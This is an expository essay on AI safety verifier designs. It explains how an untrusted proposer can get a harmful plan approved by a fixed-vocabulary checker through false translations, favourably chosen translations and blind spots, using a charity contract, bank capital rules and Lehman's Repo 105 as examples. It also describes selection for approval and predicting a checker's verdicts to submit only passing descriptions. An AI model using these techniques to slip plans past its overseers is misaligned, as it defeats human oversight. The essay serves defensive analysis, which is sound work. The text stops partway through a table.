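# How an untrusted proposer can describe a harmful plan in new concepts so that a fixed-vocabulary verifier approves it, and which translation rules prevent this

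## A trusted checker, an untrusted proposer and a plan in unfamiliar terms

Computer scientists and AI safety researchers often use a source that is not fully trusted by splitting each decision between two parties. A capable but untrusted proposer suggests a plan and argues for it, and a much simpler, trusted verifier (or checker) accepts or refuses the plan by a fixed test. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, traces the pattern to LCF, a theorem-proving system of the 1970s in which an untrusted front end produced evidence and a small trusted core checked it. AI safety researchers later adopted this split to let a powerful system act only when a simple program can confirm that the action meets a stated condition.

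The verifier checks plans against a specification that people wrote in a fixed vocabulary, chosen before the proposer developed its own concepts. When a plan involves things that vocabulary does not cover, someone has to translate it, and the verifier then judges the translation. The translation can make a harmful plan look harmless, even if every proof is valid.

### The suggester-verifier architecture

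Fallenstein and Soares (2014) formalized the split in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and wanted to know how an AI system could safely decide to rewrite itself. In their model, an agent makes one observation o from a finite set O and takes one action a from a finite set A. A function EU assigns every pair (o, a) a number between 0 and 1, the expected utility of taking action a after observation o. The agent also has a fallback policy, which assigns each observation o a default action f(o), such as doing nothing.

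The agent then goes through these steps:

1. The suggester, which is the original name for the proposer, receives o. It returns an action a and a formal proof of the sentence EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), or else it reports an error.
2. The verifier checks the proof in a formal theory T that the designers chose beforehand, for example ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.
3. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action a. In every other case it takes f(o).

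The sentence in step 1 is the target theorem. Suppose doing nothing has an expected utility of 0.5 and the suggester has found an action worth 0.7. The suggester sends the action with a proof that, under the definition of EU, the action is at least as good as doing nothing, and the agent takes it. If the suggester instead favours an action worth 0.3, the target theorem is false, so a theory that proves only truths contains no proof of it, and the agent does nothing.

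The agent either takes the fallback action, and so does exactly as well as the fallback, or takes an action that T proves is at least as good. Anyone who believes the theorems of T must therefore believe that the agent never does worse, in expected utility, than its fallback policy.

A verifier can check a proof without trusting its source. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a listed rule, so checking it takes none of the ingenuity that went into finding it. Proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof of its safety, relies on the same fact. Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, accordingly describe the suggester as "sophisticated, untrusted code" and the verifier as "simple, trustworthy code". They were trying to build this system in Botworld, a simulated grid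 whose robots can construct, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another, and where "safe" might mean that a particular robot survives. They had a partial proof that their design was correct, and estimated that implementing a self-improving Botworld agent would take about four person-years, in addition to more than 25 for the underlying tools.

In a smaller-scale example, Amin lets programs change the interpreter that runs them. Each change must come with a machine-checked proof that it is a conservative extension, which roughly means that whatever worked before still works the same way. One proposed change makes a number in the place of a function act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 while (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3. The system accepts this change but rejects one that would double every numeric result, because no such proof exists for it.

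If EU is correct, the design guarantees that every action it permits is at least as good as the fallback. The suggester may choose any of these actions, and a hostile one can choose the worst. If the definition of EU leaves out some harm, an action that causes that harm can still have a valid proof. Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge how much depends on EU. It contains essentially all of the agent's model of the environment, and the agent has it only as a definition in the language of set theory, which it need never evaluate for any particular action. Kumar and Fallenstein thought proofs about AI systems were premature because the specifications for such systems were still unclear.

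*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) describes a separate difficulty, the Löbian obstacle. It appears when the proposed action is to build a successor that relies on the same theory T, because a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

### Where a choice of description comes in

In the model as it stands, the suggester has nothing to describe. The action is a literal object, one member of the finite set A, and the target theorem contains an expression that denotes that very object. A proof about one action cannot license another. EU also has a value for every action, so no action falls outside the rule. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, restates the theorem for an agent that occupies a node A in a network of causes and effects:

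E[U | O = o, do(A := a)] ≥ E[U | O = o, do(A := f(o))]

Here U is utility, E is expectation, and "do(A := a)" means setting the node A to a and letting the consequences follow. The action is again a value of a variable, not a phrase describing one. The suggester can choose how to argue, but not which sentence it must prove or what the symbols in that sentence mean. EU may still be a bad model of the world, but that is the designers' error, and the suggester cannot make it worse by choosing different words.

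Few rules that people care about have this form. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) points out that people state their goals in high-level notions such as "money" or "flourishing humans", while an AI system's model of the world may consist of something quite different. A rule stated in such notions applies to descriptions. The specification S is a test on statements in the fixed vocabulary, so the verifier can compute S(p) for any plan p that uses only terms from that vocabulary. If p uses other terms, S(p) is undefined, and the plan neither passes nor fails.

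A bridge fills the gap. It is a rule B that translates statements in the proposer's new terms into the fixed vocabulary. The verifier then applies its test S to the translated plan, computing S(B(p)). It may run the test correctly and still approve a disastrous plan, because it checks B(p) while the agent will carry out the original plan p. The translation may be false of the plan, it may be true but leave out the harm, or someone may have picked it from several defensible translations because it passes.

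A verifier could reject every plan it cannot interpret. This is safe in the same sense as the fallback action, and it may be the right policy for some purposes. But it gives up whatever the proposer can do that its overseers had no words for, which is probably a large part of the reason to use a capable proposer.

### Why the vocabulary stays fixed while the proposer's concepts change

The terms of the specification belong to the trusted part of the system, and people have examined them and agreed on what they cover. Letting the vocabulary grow to cover new concepts is therefore risky, because a proposer that could add terms to the rule, or adjust the old ones, could change what the rule forbids.

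Some designs have no fixed verifier. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, describes the Gödel machine, a program that searches for a rewrite of its own software and a proof that the rewrite increases utility, and carries out the rewrite once it has found both. The rewrite may even destroy the part that searches for proofs. Amin describes a more guarded version, a tower of gates in which a program may change one gate's admission criteria only with the approval of the gate above. This helps control who changes what, but the question of translation remains because the gate above must also evaluate the change using criteria in its own vocabulary.

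Freezing the vocabulary matters because the verifier generally can't work out what each plan does when the proposer is more capable. A reasoner that could predict a smarter one's actions in detail would already be as smart. This observation is known as the Vingean principle, and Fallenstein and Soares made it central to the paper announced in MIRI's *New report*. The verifier therefore has to judge plans by their general properties, and it can only use properties for which it already has terms.

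The proposer, meanwhile, will replace those terms whenever a new way of representing familiar things takes less computation. A practical reasoner represents the world at several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aircraft, atoms when it does chemistry, and nuclei when it builds a reactor. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an online reference site about AI alignment, argues that a change in the most efficient way to represent something will probably come much earlier than a discovery about what it is physically made of. A designer should therefore expect the proposer's vocabulary to diverge from the checker's early, during ordinary improvement.

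### Diamonds before and after nuclear physics

An ontology, in this literature, is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that a model or language recognises. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a problem that arises without an adversary. An agent whose goal refers to entities in its ontology faces a crisis when it replaces that ontology, because the old goal may not be well-defined in the new one.

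The standard example, which Arbital works through at length, is a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible. The goal looks precise, because diamond can be measured by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The machine's model represents a carbon atom as a basic object with the type number 6 and a list of the atoms it is bound to. The goal is then a short program that counts objects of type 6 whose list contains exactly four other objects of type 6.

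Now experiments reveal nuclear physics. If the machine adopts a model made of protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in the model has type 6. The count is then zero for every possible future, however many diamonds it contains, and the goal no longer favours any action over another. The programmers may instead have restricted the machine to hypotheses built from basic atoms. According to Arbital's analysis, the simplest such hypothesis that still fits the evidence is an enormous computer made of classical atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the machine sees. The machine would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer, and nobody can say with confidence what it would do.

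A sensible person would decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by its electrons, and go on counting. This decision is a bridge. Arbital calls the step "utility rebinding" and says there is no known general formula for it. The bridge also involves a less obvious choice about whether carbon-14 counts as carbon for the purposes of the goal. Carbon-14 has eight neutrons, while most carbon nuclei have six, so it weighs more, but it forms the same chemical bonds. The old vocabulary cannot settle the question because it had no term for neutrons, and Arbital argues that the answer depends partly on what one values.

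A commenter on the Arbital page objects that the problem is an artefact of the toy example, because nobody would build a serious system by writing a model of the world by hand and pointing to the diamonds in it. The commenter argues that a system that learned from experience what "programmer" means could use the same mechanism to learn what the word means under a new physics. This seems a fair criticism of the example as an argument about agents that learn their own goals, but it has less force against a fixed-vocabulary verifier, whose concepts are deliberately written by hand. If a learned mechanism supplies the new meanings, that mechanism is the bridge between the old concepts and the new ones, and the designer still needs a reason to trust it.

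### What "adversarial" means

In the diamond story, nobody gains from choosing one bridge over another. Suppose a verifier checks plans for a vault against the rule that the amount of diamond in it may not fall, and "carbon atom" is one of the verifier's basic terms. A proposer that describes matter in terms of nuclei offers to replace the stones with others made of carbon-14, and supplies a bridge that counts every nucleus with six protons as carbon. The verifier approves the plan under that bridge. If the bridge also required six neutrons, the plan would count as removing all the diamond, and the verifier would reject it. The owner has some reason to object to the replacement, since carbon-14 is radioactive and slowly turns into nitrogen. The plan passes because the proposer also supplied the translation used to check it.

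A proposer can be adversarial without intending to deceive. For the verifier's purposes, it is adversarial when the process that produces its proposals favours those that win approval and nothing in that process favours harmlessness as such. In Amin's account the proposer can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, and a search procedure has no intentions. Soares and Fallenstein recall an experiment by Bird and Layzell that used a genetic algorithm (a search that repeatedly varies candidate designs and keeps the better ones) to design an oscillator. The algorithm produced a makeshift radio, which used the tracks on the circuit board to pick up and amplify signals from nearby computers. The radio was selected because it scored well. A simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant would have left this solution out.

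The same paper predicts that a capable agent penalised for deception will find behaviour that avoids "the technical definitions" of deception. Here too, the test itself creates the pressure to evade it. Selection can have a similar effect even when the translators are honest. If twenty engineers each translate a plan in good faith, and their manager forwards only a translation that the verifier will accept, the verifier receives a description chosen because it would pass.

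## Three ways a harmful plan can look harmless in translation

Suppose a small charity lets a purchasing program propose contracts and has a budget checker accept or refuse each one. The checker can record only payments, each with an amount, a payee and a day. Days are numbered 1 to 30, starting when the charity signs the contract. The specification allows at most £10,000 in total over those 30 days. The trustees wrote this rule because a sudden loss of £50,000 would close the charity, and they would not knowingly accept even a 10% risk of that.

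The proposing program then coins a term, "standby", for a contract under which a supplier may claim £50,000 from the charity. The checker has no entry for a promise to pay, so the program also supplies a bridge that translates standbys into payments. The bridge gives a payment of £0 for this contract, and the checker approves it. That £0 can be false, debatable or true, depending on whether and when the supplier will claim.

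### The model

Let a be an act, meaning what the charity will actually do and what follows from it. Let v(a) be the full, true description of a in the fixed vocabulary. For the budget checker, v(a) is the complete list of payments that a causes on days 1 to 30. If the charity hires a printer for £4,000 and pays on signing, v(a) has one entry (£4,000, printer, day 1). If the charity does nothing, v(a) is empty.

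As before, the proposer supplies a plan p in new terms and a bridge B, and the verifier computes S(B(p)). The verifier cannot access a or v(a). An ideal bridge would give B(p) = v(a).

De Blanc uses the same construction to carry an agent's goal over to a new model of the world. A utility function U assigns a value to each state of the old model, O₀, and a mapping φ takes states of the new model, O₁, to states of O₀, so U∘φ assigns values to the new states. In the charity's case, S takes the place of U and B takes the place of φ. But De Blanc computes φ by a set procedure that compares the structure of the two models, whereas the proposer can offer any B.

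Because v(a) is complete, a list that omits a payment is untrue even if every entry on it is correct. Also, v(a) exists only where the old terms determine what to write. "Payment" had a clear meaning for everything the charity had bought before, but that meaning may not determine how to record money the charity might have to pay.

### False bridges

In one version of the contract, the supplier will claim the £50,000 on day 20. The true description v(a) is a single payment of £50,000 on day 20, which the checker would refuse. The proposer's bridge counts only money that changes hands on signing, so it produces an empty list of payments and a total of £0. This is a false bridge because its description of the act is untrue.

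An inspector can demonstrate the error in the checker's own terms. The contract gives the date of the claim, and by day 20 the bank statement will show a payment that the description omits. Nobody can defend the £0 as a different interpretation. But the inspector needs evidence about the act that does not come from the proposer, such as the contract or the bank statement.

Testing the bridge on old cases would not have been enough. Suppose the charity's reference cases, whose correct translation everyone already agrees on, are ordinary purchases that it paid for in full on signing. A bridge that counts only money paid on signing translates them all correctly.

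*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center, describes a false bridge that passes its tests in this way. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera will show if the system takes a given series of actions. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about what the predictor has worked out. The predictor might represent what is at each position (x, y, z), while a person thinks about whether the diamond is, for example, "inside the vault" or "out of the country", so the reporter has to translate.

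The desired reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the positions and answers accordingly. The feared one, the human simulator, predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. People can supply training answers only for situations they fully understand, and the two reporters agree in those situations, so their training scores are identical. But if the system finds a plan that replaces the diamond with a fake that no one could detect on camera, the human simulator wrongly reports that the diamond is still there. The question has a true answer in ordinary words, so the human simulator is a false bridge, even though it fits every reference case.

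### Favourable bridges

Now suppose the contract changes so that the supplier has a 10% chance of claiming within 30 days and otherwise never claims. The checker's vocabulary has a term for payments but none for the chance of a payment. Someone has to decide how to translate a 10% chance of paying £50,000 into that vocabulary, and at least three translations are defensible.

| What the bridge counts | Printer's bill of £4,000, paid on signing | Standby with a 10% chance of a claim | Verdict on the standby |
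|---|---|---|---|
| Money already paid | £4,000 | £0 | Accept |
| Expected amount | £4,000 | £5,000 | Accept |
| Maximum amount | £4,000 | £50,000 | Refuse |

The three bridges agree on the printer's bill and every other reference case because in each one the charity pays a fixed sum x on signing. The money already paid is x, the expected amount is 1 × x, and the maximum is x. More purchases of this kind would not help the trustees choose between the bridges. The proposer can offer either of the bridges that lead to approval and correctly point out that it has never produced a wrong result.

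A favourable bridge is one that the proposer picks, from several that fit all the reference cases, because it gets the plan approved. A measure can also be chosen for other reasons. An insurer with thousands of independent contracts might have good reasons to count expected amounts, and an accountant might prefer to record money only when it moves. The charity's problem is that the proposer chose the measure after seeing which verdict each one would produce.

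The choice of what to count matters more as contracts accumulate. If the charity has no other spending, a checker that counts expected amounts will accept two of these standbys, with expected claims totalling £10,000, and refuse a third, while one that counts money already paid will accept any number. Twenty standbys would expose the charity to claims of up to £1 million, and if the claims are independent, the chance that at least one supplier claims is about 88%.

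An inspector who compares the £0 with the contract finds no contradiction, because the contract does not say that any money will move. Waiting to see whether the supplier claims doesn't help much either, because if it does, a defender of the expected-amount bridge can reply that things with a 10% chance sometimes happen. The inspector can detect a favourable bridge by substituting another that fits the reference cases equally well and checking whether the verdict changes. It would also help to know how many bridges the proposer tried and why it kept this one, if the inspector can find this out.

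Bank regulators have faced almost the same question about credit lines, which are promises to lend a customer money on request. Under the Basel Accords, a series of international agreements, banks must hold capital (money from shareholders that can absorb losses) in proportion to their risks. The undrawn part of a credit line is not a loan, so the rules multiply it by a "credit conversion factor" to set how much of it counts as one. Basel I, the 1988 accord, set the factor at 0% for commitments of up to one year and 50% for longer ones (Plosser and Santos, *The Cost of Bank Regulatory Capital*, 2018). Basel II, finalised in 2004, raised it to 20% for most of the shorter commitments under its standard method. *Implementing Basel 3 final* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, gives the latest standard factor as 40% for both shorter and longer commitments, with 10% for those the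 bank can cancel unconditionally.

An undrawn one-year promise to lend £50,000 has therefore counted as £0, £10,000 and £20,000 under successive rules. Records of fully drawn loans could not have shown which figure was right, because none of these factors applies to money the customer has already drawn. The regulator chose these factors. But Basel II also had an advanced method under which, as Plosser and Santos note, banks could estimate their own exposure and set the factor for each credit line, so the bank under supervision supplied the bridge between the promise and the amount counted.

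Ties of this kind also arise when nobody has an interest in the outcome. De Blanc tried his procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations and then learns that there are five. The best mapping his program found matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one and split the new middle location almost evenly between the old second and third locations, with weights of 0.503 and 0.496. The agent's goal was to stand at the right-hand end, so the split made no difference. If the goal had been to stand in the second location, the middle one would have been worth about half as much, and the designers would have had to decide whether they meant that.

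More facts may not settle such a question, as with carbon-14 in the diamond example. In a more serious case from Arbital, someone redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities. People might agree on everything about a chimpanzee's brain and still disagree about whether the new definition should include chimpanzees.

### Blind spots

Suppose instead that the supplier is certain to claim, but on day 31. The charity will lose £50,000 and close. It will pay nothing on days 1 to 30, so v(a) is the empty list and the true total is £0. All three bridges from the table give that total, because the money already paid, the expected amount and the maximum are all zero for those days. The translation contains no error, and the proposer has not exploited any ambiguity.

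If the charity does nothing, v(a) is also the empty list, so a harmful act and a harmless one have the same true description in the fixed vocabulary. An inspector who works within that vocabulary will find every entry correct and every rival bridge in agreement. To notice the harm, the inspector has to look at something the vocabulary leaves out, such as the bank balance on day 31. Even a later audit of the approval would find no mistake by the checker or the translator.

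A badly written rule can have the same effect, but it is easier to repair. If the checker could record payments on later days and the rule ignored them, the true description would include the £50,000, and the trustees could amend the rule without adding any terms. Basel I's one-year limit was a rule of this kind. Plosser and Santos report that 364-day credit lines were rare until the early 1990s and became common soon after the accord. They also found that commitments of up to a year became cheaper relative to longer ones after Basel I, and more expensive again after Basel II. A placebo test on commitments of one to two years showed no similar change. From these prices, they give a preliminary estimate that banks would pay at least five cents to reduce their required capital by a dollar.

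An undrawn 364-day credit line required the same capital as no promise at all. But the contract stated its length, and the regulators already had a term for that length, so they could close the gap by changing a number. The equal factors that Clifford Chance describes do this. The charity's checker has no number to change because it has nowhere to record "day 31".

Whether an act falls in a blind spot depends on the judge's vocabulary. A judge who sees only the camera's video will describe a safe diamond and a theft hidden by faked video in the same way. If the judge can also ask whether the diamond is on its pedestal, the two cases have different descriptions, which is why Christiano and colleagues want to question the predictor. They also consider adding more cameras and sensors but doubt that this would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans.

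### Acts with the same description get the same verdict

No improvement to the checker's rule can remove a blind spot while the vocabulary stays the same. Let D be the set of possible descriptions. A rule that judges descriptions alone is a function R that assigns either "accept" or "refuse" to each member of D. Suppose that a is harmful, b is harmless, and both have the description d, so that v(a) = v(b) = d. Then

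R(v(a)) = R(d) = R(v(b)).

The rule either accepts both acts, which lets the harm through, or refuses both, which blocks the harmless one.

The proof holds however powerful R is, even if R takes unlimited time, requires a formal proof about d, or combines the votes of a hundred experts who each see only d. If R makes random choices, it accepts a and b with equal probability. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), a preprint, describes a different kind of limit. It argues that no general procedure can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI system infallibly, completely and tractably. The obstacles there are computational, since some questions have no algorithm that always answers them and others have one that would take impractically long. The budget checker's task is trivial to compute, but its input doesn't contain the answer.

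In the charity example, a is the day-31 standby and b is doing nothing. A checker could reject the standby only by rejecting every empty list, and the charity would then have to spend money every month to stay within the rules. Doing nothing is also the natural fallback in the suggester-verifier design, and Fallenstein and Soares describe it as "at least unlikely to destroy the world". A verifier that rejected every empty list to close this blind spot would therefore reject its own fallback too.

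Conversely, if no harmful act shares a description with a harmless one, then some rule separates them perfectly: accept a description exactly when some harmless act has it. Finding this rule and writing it down may be very hard, but the vocabulary doesn't prevent it. Where blind spots do exist, the most permissive safe rule refuses every description that any harmful act has, so it also refuses the harmless acts that share those descriptions.

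Control engineers meet the same limit when a machine's supervisor has too few sensors. Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013), in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*, represent a machine's history as a string of events, and a projection P deletes the events that the sensors cannot detect. Two histories s and s′ are "lookalike" if P(s) = P(s′). If the supervisor should allow an event after s but block it after s′, it cannot do both, because it has the same information in each case. Earlier work had defined a precise condition, observability, which essentially requires lookalike histories to permit the same next steps. A supervisor can enforce exactly the desired behaviour without the machine getting stuck if and only if that behaviour is observable and also controllable, meaning that the supervisor never has to block an event that it has no power to block.

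When the condition fails, the engineer can add a sensor or settle for only part of the desired behaviour. It is not always obvious how much to give up, because two behaviours that a supervisor can enforce separately may combine into one that it cannot enforce. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a stricter condition that always leaves a single largest part of the desired behaviour to fall back on. They recommend it for systems where sensors are too few or too expensive.

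The same invariance is a deliberate choice in welfare economics. Sen (1977) observes in *On Weights and Measures* that many principles for judging social welfare exclude some type of information, so that the judgement stays the same however that information varies. Choosing a verifier's vocabulary has this effect whether or not anyone intends it. When the trustees limited the record to 30 days, they made everything after day 30 irrelevant to the verdict.

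A better bridge cannot help with this. A bridge that fully and truthfully describes both acts gives them the same description, so a bridge that describes them differently must misdescribe at least one. For example, the trustees could insist on entering a day-31 claim as a payment on day 30, and the checker would then refuse the contract. That might be sensible, but the entry would be untrue. The person who wrote the instruction, rather than the checker, would have told the two acts apart, because writing it required knowing about day 31.

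Requirements on the translation can help considerably with the other two failures. A designer can catch false bridges by tying the verdict to the act (*Checking the act itself and treating descriptions as hints*), requiring definitions in the old terms (*Requiring a definition that can replace each new term*) or comparing the translation with the plan's effects (*Requiring the translation to match what the plan does*). The designer can counter favourable bridges by not letting the proposer choose the wording (*Letting the checker write the claim to be proved*) or the bridge (*Deciding between translations that all fit the known cases*). But even if every such requirement succeeded, the verifier would receive only v(a), so blind spots need a different kind of measure (*Handling harms that the vocabulary cannot express*). Selection for approval favours all three failures (*Why a search for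 approval finds such descriptions*).

### Reading the new terms directly

One possible fix is to have the verifier read the new terms directly instead of a translation. A verifier that had the concept of a standby could detect the £50,000 and the date of the claim.

The trustees could add a rule that the checker must refuse any standby with a maximum claim above £10,000, whatever the date, and it would then refuse all three versions of the contract. But its vocabulary would now include "standby", "maximum claim" and dates after day 30, so it would no longer be fixed. The new checker has a more detailed v(a) and fewer blind spots, but the proof still applies to it. For instance, a contract that obliges the charity to hand over its only van involves no payment and no standby, so it has the same description as doing nothing.

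This repair also depends on the trustees understanding standbys well enough to write the rule. If the proposer supplies the definition, it can say that a standby costs nothing until the supplier makes a claim. That would reintroduce the money-already-paid bridge inside the trusted part of the system, where people are less likely to question it.

Another possibility is to train a separate system to read the proposer's concepts. The reporter in the vault example is such a system, but its designers still have to find out whether they have trained the direct translator or the human simulator. Arbital considers having programmers inspect the AI system's model themselves, and warns that they might have to repeat this after every change of ontology. It adds that this could work in practice if the programmers can read the changes fast enough, or if routine changes leave some levels of the model intact.

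People can keep extending a vocabulary by hand if new terms arrive slowly enough to study each one, and bank regulators have done so for decades. Even so, sixteen years passed between the accord that gave rise to the 364-day credit line and the accord that put a charge on most such lines. A proposer that coins several terms a day would leave the trustees no time to study any of them.

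## Why a search for approval finds such descriptions

A randomly chosen bridge would occasionally be false or happen to favour approval. A proposer selected for approval offers such bridges far more often, because selection discards refused descriptions and keeps accepted ones. AI safety researchers have mostly studied a narrower problem, in which a search gets round a ban by finding a different act. A proposer that also supplies the translation can keep the same act and change only the words used to describe it.

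### Blocking one strategy promotes its neighbour

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gives an example in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*. A cleaning robot rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase, so its owners add a rule against breaking white vases. On the next run it breaks a blue one. They add a rule for blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones, and the list of rules keeps growing.

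The robot broke the first vase because rushing scored well, and a ban on breaking white vases leaves rushing almost as attractive as before. If a search favours an act X and someone blocks X, the next-best option is likely to be a similar act X′ just outside the ban. Researchers call X′ the nearest unblocked strategy. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the real example of Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which played a naval wargame and several times found a nearby strategy after the rules changed.

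The pattern depends on three conditions:

1. Something is searching for acts that meet a criterion, so a ban on X can lead it to an X′ that meets the same criterion.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the near neighbours of X. Noughts and crosses is not. The board has nine squares, and a ban on the centre leaves no other square that is almost the centre.
3. The searcher has no complete definition of what people want. Chess programs do have one, since the rules fully define a win, and nobody has to patch them against one bad position after another.

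### Why the result tends to be extreme

The replacement is often stranger than the original. Yudkowsky argues in *Edge instantiation* that the highest-scoring solution to many problems lies at the edge of what the rules permit. His best-known example concerns Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile, which they would learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful system would fill space with microscopic smiley faces. The score rises with the number of smiles but doesn't depend on their size, so the highest-scoring solution makes each one as small as possible. He credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the general point that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values.

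Ambiguity does more damage when a system optimises. If an instruction covers many outcomes and the system picks one at random, the result will often be fairly ordinary, but an optimiser picks an extreme outcome every time.

Yudkowsky hypothesizes that patches tend to move the solution to another edge, but he does not claim that the problem is unsolvable. In a second example, an agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. The owner then forbids it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, so it uses less than that to build other agents, which flood the workplace.

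A specification in a fixed vocabulary can only constrain features it has terms for, so it leaves many others unconstrained. In the charity's case, one of these was the date of a claim after day 30. If a later claim raises the proposer's score even slightly, the search will move the date to where the checker can't detect it, even though the search isn't designed to hide it.

### When only the wording has to change

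Let V(a) be the score that the selection process gives to an act a, such as its profit. If the verifier always received the true description v(a), the proposer would face this problem:

maximise V(a) over acts a, subject to S(v(a)) = accept.

A proposer that supplies its own bridge faces an easier one, where p is its plan for carrying out a:

maximise V(a) over pairs (a, B), subject to S(B(p)) = accept.

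The proposer can get an act approved if any available bridge permits it, so adding a bridge can enlarge the set of permitted acts but never shrink it. If one bridge permits 10 of 1,000 harmful plans and a second permits a different 10, a proposer that can use either can get 20 approved.

Bans also achieve less if the proposer can redescribe X, because the nearest unblocked strategy is then X itself under another name, and the proposer gives up nothing. When a ban instead forces the search from X to X′, the proposer usually has to give something up. The ban on breaking white vases, for example, does at least save the white vases.

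Even noughts and crosses becomes unsafe if the player may write moves in a new notation and supply the conversion table. Suppose a checker refuses any move to the centre. The player can call the centre "K" and list K in the table as the top left corner, so that a move to the centre is checked as a move to the corner. The game still has only nine squares and the same simple moves, but the number of possible notations is unlimited, which makes the domain rich in the sense of the second condition.

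That conversion table is a false bridge, and anyone who looks at the board can expose it. If inspectors do this regularly, false bridges stop getting approved, and the search selects what inspectors cannot refute: favourable bridges and blind spots. A designer who deals with one of the three failures should expect the other two to become more common.

### One hundred tries at a 1% error rate

Some simple arithmetic shows how much repeated tries matter. Suppose a plan is harmful and the verifier wrongly accepts any one bridge for it with probability p. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in n tries is

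1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, a single try almost always fails. In the earlier example, twenty honest engineers each translate the plan, and their manager forwards only a translation that will pass. That would get the plan through 18% of the time. The chance reaches 63% after 100 tries and 99% after 500. It rises because someone discards the verifier's correct refusals, even though the verifier is equally reliable on every try.

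The assumption of independence will often be wrong. If all the errors had a single cause, so that the verifier accepted either every bridge for a plan or none, 100 tries would do no better than one. For an intermediate case, suppose that 10% of harmful plans are confusing, and that the verifier accepts 10% of the bridges for them but makes no mistakes on the other plans. The average error rate is still 1%, but 100 tries on a randomly chosen plan now succeed only about 10% of the time. However, the proposer can also change plans. If it has 20 harmful plans that would serve its purpose, the chance that at least one is confusing is 88%.

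Dependence between tries can also help the proposer. If exactly one bridge in every hundred works, and the proposer never repeats a failed one, it is certain to find a working bridge within 100 tries. Without any assumption about dependence, the chance of at least one error in n tries is at most n × p, where p is the error rate per try. A designer who wants to keep that chance to 1% over 100 tries therefore needs an error rate of 0.01% or less per try.

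The obvious way to establish such a rate is to test the verifier on bridges drawn at random. Suppose it makes no errors on 300 of them. If the true error rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is just under 1%. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate on random bridges is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests without an error.

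These figures apply to a proposer that draws its bridges from the same distribution as the tester. They are very little help in predicting the error rate for a proposer that chooses its bridges deliberately. Suppose there are a million possible bridges and the verifier wrongly accepts 100 of them. The random error rate is 0.01%, and a test of 300 random bridges will find no errors 97% of the time. A proposer that can work out which 100 bridges the verifier wrongly accepts will use one of them every time, and the verifier's error rate on its harmful plans will be 100%.

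Limiting the number of submissions may not limit how many descriptions a proposer can try. Because the verifier's test is simple and fixed, a capable proposer may be able to predict its verdicts, discard the descriptions that would fail, and submit only one that will pass, leaving one submission and one approval in the log.

### Lehman Brothers' Repo 105

Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank that went bankrupt in September 2008, left an unusually full record of people looking for a description that would pass a test. *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), prepared for the bankruptcy court, devotes a section to a transaction that Lehman called Repo 105.

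An ordinary repurchase agreement, or repo, is in substance a short-term loan. A bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back later for the same amount plus interest. At the time, lenders typically wanted about $102 of high-quality securities for every $100 of cash. The bank kept the securities on its balance sheet and recorded a debt.

Lehman recorded a Repo 105 as a sale instead of a loan. It handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash, using the same documents, the same securities and largely the same counterparties as in its ordinary repos. It still received the income from the securities and still had to repay the cash with interest, usually after seven to ten days.

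Lehman justified this under SFAS 140, the American accounting standard for such transfers, which allowed a firm to record a sale only if it had given up control of the asset. A firm that had agreed to buy the asset back still had control if it held enough cash or other collateral to pay for "substantially all" of a replacement. The standard set no exact threshold, but under its guidance, arrangements with as much as 98% typically met this condition and others typically fell well outside it. An ordinary repo gave Lehman $100 against $102 of securities, or 98%. A Repo 105 gave it $100 against $105, or about 95%. Lehman concluded that this was not enough to pay for substantially all of a replacement, and that it had therefore given up control of the securities and sold them. It recorded no debt for the $100, only a $5 asset for its right to buy back $105 of securities for $100.

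A firm could use a Repo 105 to lower its reported leverage without reducing what it owed. For example, a firm with $1,000 of assets and $50 of shareholders' equity has leverage (assets divided by equity) of 20. It raises $100 through a repo and uses the cash to repay other debts. With an ordinary repo, its assets rise to $1,100 and then fall back to $1,000, so its leverage stays at 20. With a Repo 105, the $105 of securities leave the balance sheet and are replaced by $100 of cash and the $5 asset. Repaying the debts then reduces total assets to $900, and reported leverage falls to 18.

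Lehman did this on a very large scale. The figures below compare its reported net leverage, a version of the ratio that leaves out certain assets, with what it would have been without these transactions.

| End of quarter | Repo 105 outstanding | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
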